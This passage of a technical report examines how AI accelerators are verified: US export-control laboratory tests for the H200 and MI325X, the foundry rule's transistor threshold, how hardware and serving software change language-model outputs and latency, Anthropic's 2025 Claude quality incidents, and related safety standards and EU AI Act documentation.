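| H200, 16-bit | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| H200, 8-bit | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| MI325X, 16-bit | 1,307.4 | 16 | 20,918 |
| MI325X, 8-bit | 2,614.9 | 8 | 20,919 |

Both chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the length doesn't change the TPP. Whether the quoted speed assumes sparsity matters more. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives the H200's speed as 3,958 TFLOPS, which is the sparse 8-bit figure. Multiplying that by 8 gives 31,664, far over the limit, so an exporter who mistakenly used the sparse figure from the datasheet would disqualify the chip.

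The H200's TPP is 25% below the limit of 21,000, and its memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s is 26% below the bandwidth limit. The MI325X's calculated memory bandwidth of 6,144 GB/s is 5.5% below the limit, but its TPP is only 0.4% below. AMD's peak figure assumes a clock of 2,100 MHz and 304 active compute units. The chip's TPP would exceed 21,000 if the clock were 2,109 MHz or if 306 compute units were active.

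Measurement error is often larger than 0.4%. Sinha and colleagues found that repeated runs on one GPU varied by 0.12% to 6% in the clusters they studied, and MLPerf's auditors ignore differences of up to 2%. If a laboratory could measure TPP directly and got 20,918 with a standard uncertainty of 1%, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that the true value was over the limit. To be 95% sure that the true value was under the limit, the laboratory would need a standard uncertainty below 0.24%.

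### What the exporter declares and the laboratory confirms

The licence application must state five properties of the chip. BIS's list of what the laboratory must be able to confirm includes four of them.

| Property | Exporter declares | Laboratory's list | Limit in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | yes | yes | below 21,000 |
| Total memory bandwidth | yes | yes | below 6,500 GB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | yes | yes | none |
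| Memory in the chip's package | yes | yes | none |
| Peak power at maximum TPP | yes | no | none |

BIS defines the two bandwidths more carefully than most datasheets do. Interconnect bandwidth is the sum of both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, including the link to the main processor but not links to other chips in the same package. The MI325X has eight links of 128 GB/s, which total 1,024 GB/s. The H200 has 900 GB/s over NVLink and 128 GB/s over PCIe, which total 1,028 GB/s. Memory bandwidth covers memory chips inside and outside the package, and an exporter that leaves any memory traffic out of one total must include it in the other.

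The laboratory has to confirm that the four values are "at or below" those in the application, so it compares the chip with the exporter's declaration instead of the legal limit. An H200 with a declared TPP of 15,832 would fail if its actual TPP were 17,000, although 17,000 is within the legal limit. An exporter could avoid this by declaring 20,999 for every chip. BIS makes that harder by asking for an explanation of any change in the specifications since the model's launch.

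A chip that is 30% slower than declared still performs "at or below" the declared level. But elsewhere in the rule, BIS requires the laboratory to certify that the described capabilities "are accurate", which would not be true of such a chip. The looser "at or below" reading fits the regulator's purpose better, since a slow chip does not harm export policy. A Chinese buyer should therefore not treat the certificate as evidence that the chips are as fast as the seller promised.

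### Independence, sampling and revocation

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the tests there. No company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export except its fee.

The laboratory test is a third-party check in the basic sense, but the exporter chooses the laboratory. A laboratory that rejects shipments may lose a large customer to a more lenient competitor. In its explanation of the rule, BIS writes that laboratories must be free of any ties to manufacturers. But the binding text covers only financial interests in the sale, so a laboratory that earns most of its income from other work for NVIDIA might still qualify. BIS also does not require laboratories to be accredited.

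Every shipment needs a review before it leaves the country. The laboratory may test a representative sample of a batch instead of every chip. The exporter may apply for a licence before the tests, but must obtain the certificate and send it to BIS before exporting anything.

BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason". Exporters who use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS that they have chosen another one. The risk of losing this business gives laboratories a reason to be careful. BIS has not specified what would happen to shipments the laboratory had already certified.

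### A slow test does not prove a slow chip

BIS sets no test method, sample size or rule for handling uncertainty. The lack of a test method is the most serious gap, because the obvious way to test a chip's speed cannot establish an upper limit on that speed.

The speed that a program reaches is

measured speed = theoretical peak × efficiency,

where efficiency is at most 1. To get an upper limit on the peak from a measurement, the tester would have to know the efficiency, and the usual way to calculate efficiency is to divide the measured speed by the peak.

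The error could be large. If a test reached 60% efficiency, as the best library routines do on AMD's MI300A, a chip with a true TPP of 35,000 would have a measured TPP of 21,000. At the 84% efficiency that the microbenchmark reached, a chip with a true TPP of 25,000 would give the same result. An exporter could also lower the reading without falsifying data, by setting a lower power limit or using an instruction that runs at half speed, as some 4-bit instructions do on the DGX Spark.

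A better method is to find an upper limit for each factor in the peak formula: the number of matrix units, the operations per unit per cycle and the clock speed.

The driver reports how many compute units are active, but the laboratory also needs to know how many the chip contains and whether anyone could reactivate the unused ones. Makers often switch off part of a chip so that they can sell it even if a few units are defective, and two extra compute units would put the MI325X over the limit. The laboratory could open one chip and count the units under a microscope, since all chips of the same design share a layout. It would need design documents to find out whether the maker disabled the unused units permanently or only through firmware.

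Operations per cycle are easier to check. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's MI300A results, corrected for the actual clock speed, matched the datasheet to within 0.02%, much less than the MI325X's margin of 0.4%. However, their test covers only the instructions they tried, and an undocumented instruction might perform more operations per cycle. A description of the matrix unit's circuits, such as the number of multipliers, would rule that out.

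The maximum clock speed is the hardest of the three to verify. A test measures how fast the chip ran that day, but the maximum depends on firmware settings. The laboratory would have to read these settings, check that the firmware carries the maker's signature, and confirm that the owner cannot install a version with a higher limit. BIS does not require a second test after export, so a later firmware update could make an accurate certificate out of date.

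Memory bandwidth has a milder form of the same problem. The laboratory can calculate it by multiplying the number of memory connections by the highest transfer rate the chip supports, but a STREAM test on a GB10 machine reached only about three quarters of the declared bandwidth.

With this approach, the MI325X's small margin is no longer a problem, because the number of units is a whole number and a laboratory can measure clock speed far more precisely than 0.4%. If the laboratory only times matrix multiplications, no realistic margin would be large enough.

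Design documents come from the maker, so a laboratory that relies on them is partly checking one of the maker's statements against another. The check is still useful if the documents give a measurable figure, such as the number of cycles an instruction takes, and the laboratory confirms it on the chip. But a much weaker check may also satisfy the rule. Under the note that defines TPP, exporters must assume the highest speed the maker claims in its literature, and BIS requires only that the laboratory "review" each shipment. A laboratory could therefore argue that it met the requirement by multiplying a figure from AMD's datasheet by 16 to get the TPP.

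The missing sample size matters less for studying the layout, for which one chip is enough, than for finding a few faster chips that someone has mixed into a shipment. The laboratory could quickly read the model, active units and clock limit of every chip, and run the slower tests only on a sample.

The export rule has no provision for measurement uncertainty, so it is unclear whether "at or below" applies to the reading itself or requires a guard band, which is a margin that allows for measurement error. BIS issued the rule without a public comment period, so laboratories had no formal opportunity to ask about this.

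### The foundry rule and its transistor count

A year earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used a different kind of evidence. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule, applies to factories that make chips to other companies' designs and to firms that package those chips. A factory may not know what a customer's chip can do, so if the customer lies about it, the factory could supply an AI accelerator to a company that isn't allowed to have one.

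Under the foundry rule, the factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. The rule originally allowed three ways to overcome this presumption. One is to show that BIS has approved or authorised the designer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes another, in which an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

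The packaging company only has to estimate the number of transistors. It multiplies the area of each piece of silicon by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, and adds up the results. A chip of 250 square millimetres, made in a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, has an estimated 25 billion transistors, so it passes.

This figure works well as an upper limit because it includes any units that the maker has switched off, and neither slow software nor a low clock setting can reduce it. The packaging company can also measure the area without trusting the designer. But the transistor figure is a crude measure of AI performance. The H200 has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A chip with just under 30 billion transistors and the same TPP per transistor would pass the transistor test, but BIS would restrict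 it because its TPP would be about 5,900 and restrictions on data-centre chips start at 4,800.

The foundry rule relies on an attestation from a packaging company with a commercial interest in the order, while the 2026 rule requires an outside laboratory to examine the hardware. The laboratory is more independent, but a timed speed test is easier to manipulate than the packaging company's figure. BIS could combine the two approaches by requiring laboratories to report the chip's silicon area and number of units along with its TPP. An H200 with an unexpected die size would then attract attention even if it ran slowly during the test.

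### Arguments for and against third-party testing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that outside laboratories produce credible results because they are impartial, unlike makers' own test facilities. There is a good case for this, since the exporter profits from the sale and has a reason to understate the performance of a chip that is close to the limit. Without outside laboratories, BIS would have to test the hardware itself or accept the exporter's word. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which announced the rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler argued that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry.

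The announcement also said that tests would cover the chips' "performance and security", but the rule specifies no security property for the laboratory to check. The rule's questions to exporters about physical security concern the buyer's building.

Many critics object to the sales rather than the tests. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions* reports deep concern among China hawks in Washington. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that buyers can redirect chips after import and hide the real user behind shell companies. A laboratory in the United States cannot detect either. There was already little doubt about the speed of the H200 and MI325X, which are well-known products with published specifications, but the identity of the user is much harder to verify.

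Another criticism is that the tests are a way to collect money. President Trump had announced that the government would take 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales to China, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* calls the testing requirement an ingenious but legally dubious solution. The requirement brings chips from Taiwan into the United States on their way to China, which lets the US government charge an import duty. The critic also writes that the government must certify the laboratories, but the rule contains no such requirement.

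The requirement to test on US soil is consistent with a revenue purpose, since a laboratory in Taiwan could measure the same chips just as accurately. But it does not prove that purpose, because a domestic location also makes it easier for US officials to inspect the laboratory and the shipment.

*BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns of "certification risk" and predicts applications from exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply". BIS reserves the right to check an exporter's statements by any method it considers appropriate. Without an agreed test, an exporter and its laboratory could in good faith get a lower figure than BIS later does.

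### Shipments and amendments since January 2026

In February 2026, NVIDIA obtained a licence to export a small number of H200s to China, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25% duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the two companies had received 10,000 chips each by August. The first shipments made up less than 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre revenue of $89 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

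*Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a much larger number, an estimated 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for onward shipment in November. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with sales of less than $0.9 billion in the summer quarter and NVIDIA's forecast of no such revenue from China in the next quarter. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so any of these chips that NVIDIA exported under the new policy should already have a laboratory certificate.

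BIS does not appear to have published a list of laboratories, and no laboratory seems to have announced that it does this work. The certificates go to BIS through its licensing system, and the rule does not require anyone to publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the laboratories measured the chips, studied design documents or compared the application with a datasheet. BIS could answer much of the criticism by publishing the test method, even if it kept the results for each shipment confidential.

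The known disputes concern other parts of the process. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, cites a report by The Information that Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* refers to approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses. Stanciuc also reports that NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that the company had stopped selling licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, so laboratories may have few shipments to test for now.

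The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the foundry rule more than the laboratory requirement. After the agency stopped enforcing a related rule in May 2025, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China urged it to clarify that the foundry rule still applied. In April 2026, BIS (2026) gave chip designers until the end of the year to apply for approved status. An interim rule of 19 November then gave factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers without that status, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list the H200 laboratory test among the main changes.

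The November rule also adds a licence requirement for exporters who supply a data centre anywhere in the world knowing that it will provide companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to 758 H200s or 574 MI325Xs. The total depends on the TPP declared for each chip and on the operator's account of who uses the chips, and no laboratory has to confirm it.

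## What a nonconforming device does to an AI system

People who run an AI system worry that a nonconforming chip may make the system's answers arrive too late or differ from those it gave in testing. Export regulators have a different concern, that the chip may be too fast.

### Late answers

A hypothetical voice assistant must finish each answer within one second. It runs on one H200, reads a 2,000-token prompt and writes up to 200 tokens. Its model has 8 billion parameters in a 16-bit format. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of one such model's weights as 15.94 GiB, or 17.1 GB. The chip has to read all the weights for every token it writes.

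The H200's declared memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s. Suppose a healthy chip sustains 80% of that, or 3,840 GB/s, and processes the prompt at 600 TFLOPS. Leaving out attention and the network, the times are

prompt: 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 operations ÷ 600 TFLOPS ≈ 0.05 s

answer: 200 × 17.1 GB ÷ 3,840 GB/s ≈ 0.89 s.

| Chip | Prompt | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.05 s | 0.89 s | 0.94 s |
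| 10% less arithmetic speed | 0.06 s | 0.89 s | 0.95 s |
| 10% less memory bandwidth | 0.05 s | 0.99 s | 1.04 s |

Losing a tenth of the memory bandwidth makes the assistant miss its deadline here, but an equal loss of arithmetic speed does almost no harm. A buyer who had timed only matrix multiplication would have accepted the chip with the slow memory. On that chip, answers of up to 191 tokens still arrive on time, so users would see an intermittent fault.

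A planner can also miss the deadline with a healthy chip. A calculation using the datasheet's 4,800 GB/s gives 265 tokens in the second, but the healthy chip in this example produces only 212.

When many users share a server, a small loss of speed can cause a much longer wait. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrival and service times, the average response time is

1 / (s − a),

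where s is the number of requests the server can finish per second and a is the number that arrive. If s is 10 and a is 8.5, the average is 0.67 seconds. If the server is 10% slower, s falls to 9 and the average rises to 2 seconds. To get back to 0.67 seconds, the operator has to send each server 7.5 requests per second instead of 8.5, which takes 13% more servers. Real servers process requests in batches, so the numbers will differ, but their waiting times also climb steeply near full load.

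Missing memory limits how much conversation a server can hold. When Cooper and colleagues reduced the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 1 GiB and its temporary storage by 0.4 GiB, the server had room for about 4,000 more tokens. By that measure, each missing GiB would reduce the server's capacity by roughly 3,000 tokens.

### Why the same model writes different text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. With greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. But chips and libraries round differently, and when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one is chosen. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers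 differ from that word on.

If each token has a small chance p of changing, the chance that an answer of L tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

Cooper and colleagues' measurements imply that each token has very roughly a 0.2 to 0.5% chance of changing between GPU types in BF16. At 0.3%, a 300-token answer has a 59% chance of changing.

A changed answer may still be correct. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). In BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on a set of 30 contest problems, where each problem counts for 3.3 points, and 1.04 points on a set of 500 problems. In FP32, the standard deviations were 0 and 0.12 points. The length of the model's BF16 answers to the contest problems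 had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, so rounding can also affect whether an answer arrives on time.

Yuan and colleagues report these figures for all 12 set-ups together, so readers cannot tell how much the GPU type contributed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) has the same problem, since it reports large differences in score for the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory.

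### Separating the chip from batching and software

Cooper and colleagues compared an A100, an L40S and an H100 using the same software versions and batch size. Depending on the model and the test, 31 to 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the three GPUs. To measure the effect of batching, they repeated the runs on the same GPU, where only the mix of requests in each batch could change. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, 6 to 25% of the pairs of runs differed, and in the other two none did. With three runs, if 25% of pairs differ, at most 38% of problems can be affected. Even allowing for this, changing the GPU had the larger effect in every combination.

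Part of this "hardware" effect comes from software, because NVIDIA's libraries choose different routines on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues wrote their own routines, which add FP32 numbers in a fixed order. With these routines, all three GPUs produced identical text in eleven of the twelve combinations, and only one problem differed in the twelfth. Rounding had therefore caused nearly all the earlier differences, and the GPUs were not faulty.

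Test runs that continued past midnight showed differences of up to 37.6% that looked like a hardware effect. The cause was the prompt template of Meta's Llama 3.2, which inserts the current date. Using the same date in every run removed the differences.

The same model can give different answers even on closely related cards. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, both from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, using a server mode that keeps batching from affecting the results. About 58% of one model's answers differed between the two cards, but the study's conclusions stayed the same.

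Much of the variation in a model's score occurs even on the same type of hardware. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of the language model Qwen3-14B's score on a science test was 5.43 points on H800 GPUs alone and 6.81 on a mixture of GPUs. The variance on H800s alone was therefore about 64% of the variance on the mixture. More precise arithmetic helps reduce the part that comes from hardware. In *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models that fill in many words at once, scores differed between GPU types in BF16 but agreed to two decimal places in FP32.

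AI models can score similarly on chips from different makers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) compared seven models on the H200 and the MI300X and found accuracy gaps of 0.24 to 0.94 points. Changing the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, had a larger effect in every model Roig checked. An eighth model, DeepSeek V3.1, invented facts in response to 14.4% of trick questions on the MI300X and 6.4% on the H200. Roig suspects the serving software, because the two machines ran versions built about two months apart.

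Software alone can make a large difference to a model's scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models on the same type of GPU with six serving programs, and the scores on a set of school maths problems differed by 11 points for one model and 17 for another. Without one of the programs, Ollama, the gaps shrink to about 1 and 6 points.

A total score can also hide changes in individual answers. When *JET* (2026) switched between CUDA and Vulkan, two software interfaces to the GPU, on a single RTX 4090, 12 to 16 of 570 multiple-choice answers changed. Many of the changes cancelled out because some answers became correct and others became wrong. A company that tests its product with one interface and ships it with the other could report the same accuracy even though 2 to 3% of its customers' results have changed.

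All these differences arose between devices not known to be faulty. An undocumented rounding rule therefore matters to a system's users even when no buyer could claim that the device fails to meet its specification. A chip with a silent fault adds errors that a working chip would not make, and some of these errors can permanently harm a model during training.

### Degraded Claude responses in 2025

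In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

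On 25 August, Anthropic installed a wrong configuration on some TPU servers. These servers then sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault was in XLA, the compiler that translates programs into TPU instructions. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some steps to FP32 to save time, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround, which it removed in late August 2025 when it fixed the mismatch. The workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the bug made a fast, approximate method for finding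 the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5, suspected it on two other models, and switched to an exact method.

Anthropic reports no defective chips. The routing error and the wrong configuration were its own mistakes, and testing a chip against its datasheet could not have found them. The compiler bug is harder to classify. ISO/IEC TR 17903 counts the enabling software as part of a machine learning device, so by that definition a TPU is faulty if its compiler makes it drop the most probable token, even if every circuit works.

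Users could not identify the faults from Claude's answers. Claude normally chooses its words partly at random, so one odd reply is weak evidence of a fault. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms. Routing was "sticky", meaning that if a user's request reached the wrong server, their later requests would probably go there too, while most other users noticed nothing.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem too, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the faulty routing affected few requests. In early August, it would have sent about eight questions from a 1,000-question test to the wrong servers. Even if all eight answers were wrong, the score would fall by at most 0.8 points, while chance alone moves a score of about 80% by 1.3 points. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the compiler bug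 appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were running.

Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use. Users complained again in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes those complaints to three changes to its products and states that the systems running the models were unaffected.

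### What safety and security standards ask

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its control systems working correctly. For example, a machine may need to stop when a person comes too close. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the international text ISO/IEC TR 5469. Like TR 17903, it is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements.

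Its short clause on AI hardware states that hardware faults can disturb a program's inputs, its outputs or the order of its steps, and that reliable hardware is therefore as important for AI as for other software. It refers to two older standards for the kinds of fault to consider, IEC 61508-2 for electronic safety systems in general and ISO 26262-11 for chips in cars.

TR 5469 states that deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to soft errors, which are temporary bit flips. It suggests deliberately changing individual weights to find the parts of a network where an error would be dangerous. This guidance doesn't cover permanently defective chips, which often get several bits wrong at once, as Tung and colleagues found.

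The more practical advice in TR 5469 is about the system around the model. A simple non-AI controller can take over when something looks wrong, a supervisor can restrict the model to safe actions, or several models can vote. Models that vote should run on different chips, because a fault in a shared chip could corrupt all their outputs.

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, covers the security of the whole computer in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026). The specification applies to data centres and to computers installed close to where they are used. It requires a platform to have secure boot, which checks the startup software for tampering. A platform that trains models must also detect abnormal behaviour in chips, servers and the network, and be able to resume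 training afterwards.

Monitoring the accelerators themselves is only a recommendation. The platform should track values such as temperature and power, and respond to abnormal ones by slowing the accelerator or moving its work elsewhere. These readings would reveal an overheating chip but probably not one that miscalculates, since ByteDance's silently faulty GPUs had normal temperatures. Slowing a chip can also make a system miss its deadline, so designers of products with fixed response times have to test those products at the reduced speed.

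### Hardware in the EU AI Act's documentation

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to prepare technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the documentation must describe the hardware on which the system is intended to run and, where applicable, how the system interacts with external hardware and software. It must also list the relevant software and firmware versions and any requirements for updating them.

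These points require the provider to describe the system but not to test the chip. A provider who names the GPU model and firmware version gives an inspector something to compare with the installed machine. The inspector would learn more if the provider also listed the number format, the serving software, the power limit and the hardware used for the accuracy tests, since each can change the system's speed or its answers.

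The European Union has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and simplifies documentation for smaller companies. Machinery now comes under its own regulation, to which the European Commission must add matching AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

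A system on the market before the new dates can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. The amendment's explanation of this rule does not mention accelerators. A provider that switches to a newer GPU might argue that the design is unchanged because the model is the same. If most of the generated texts change, as they did in several of the comparisons above, an authority could reasonably ask for new test results before accepting that argument.

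### Which checks suit which deployment

The right amount of checking depends on who controls the hardware and what an error would cost.

| Deployment | Before release | In operation | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop application | Compare individual answers on each supported type of chip and software interface | Short speed test and known-answer test at first start and after driver updates | Use the main processor or a smaller model |
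| Cloud service | Test every server, and send the same prompts to every hardware platform | Repeat fixed prompts on live servers and compare servers with one another | Remove the server or reverse the software change |
| Safety-related product | Time the final hardware in the worst permitted conditions, and inject faults | Repeat known-answer tests and check outputs with a second chip or a non-AI limit | Switch to a safe fallback |

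The developer of a laptop application never sees most of the machines it will run on, so they can't run long stress tests on them. A test of a few seconds would still have shown a user like Warden that the NPU was slower than the main processor. The known-answer test should allow for normal rounding, or it will reject chips that work correctly.

A cloud provider should also record which chip and software version produced each answer. It can then sort complaints by server, which would have made the pattern in Anthropic's case easier to see. Customers usually can't inspect the systems behind the service, but they can send a fixed set of prompts every day and agree with the provider on a maximum response time for, say, 99% of requests.

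For a safety-related product, the worst-case response time matters more than the average. A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so its maker has to know how quickly a hot chip responds at its lowest permitted clock speed. The maker should also hold the chip model, firmware and libraries fixed, and repeat the tests when any of them changes.

### Whether testing the finished system is enough

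Some developers will object that checking devices is unnecessary, because customers have no reason to care whether a matrix unit reaches its declared speed if the finished system answers correctly and on time.

The objection is sound for speed if the test uses the same machine, software and load as the real service. A complete test includes delays that no datasheet lists, and TR 5469 recommends physical tests partly because the effect of hardware delays on control loops is hard to simulate. System tests are also the only way to find faults like Anthropic's routing error. For a laptop application whose mistakes do little harm, they may be the only tests worth doing.

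System tests are much weaker at finding rare errors. A week-long test that noticed every wrong result would have only a 14% chance of exposing Google's median faulty chip. A real test would miss some errors because the model often recovers from them. Suppose a safety function may fail dangerously no more than once in 10 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the maker would need about 30 million hours without a failure. The maker therefore also needs evidence about the parts, such as the chip's fault rate and the share of faults that its built-in checks detect.

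A test of one finished product is also weak evidence about the next one, which contains a different chip. The result may not last even on the tested machine. A card with a memory defect will run a small model perfectly if the model doesn't use the defective part, and fail when the developer installs a larger one that does.

TR 5469 treats system-level testing as a complement to more detailed checks. It also notes that tests cannot cover a trained model as efficiently as ordinary software, because the model's internal structure does not correspond to the parts of the problem it solves. A failed system test rarely shows whether the model, the compiler or the chip caused the failure, so a buyer who wants the vendor to replace a chip still needs a test of that chip.
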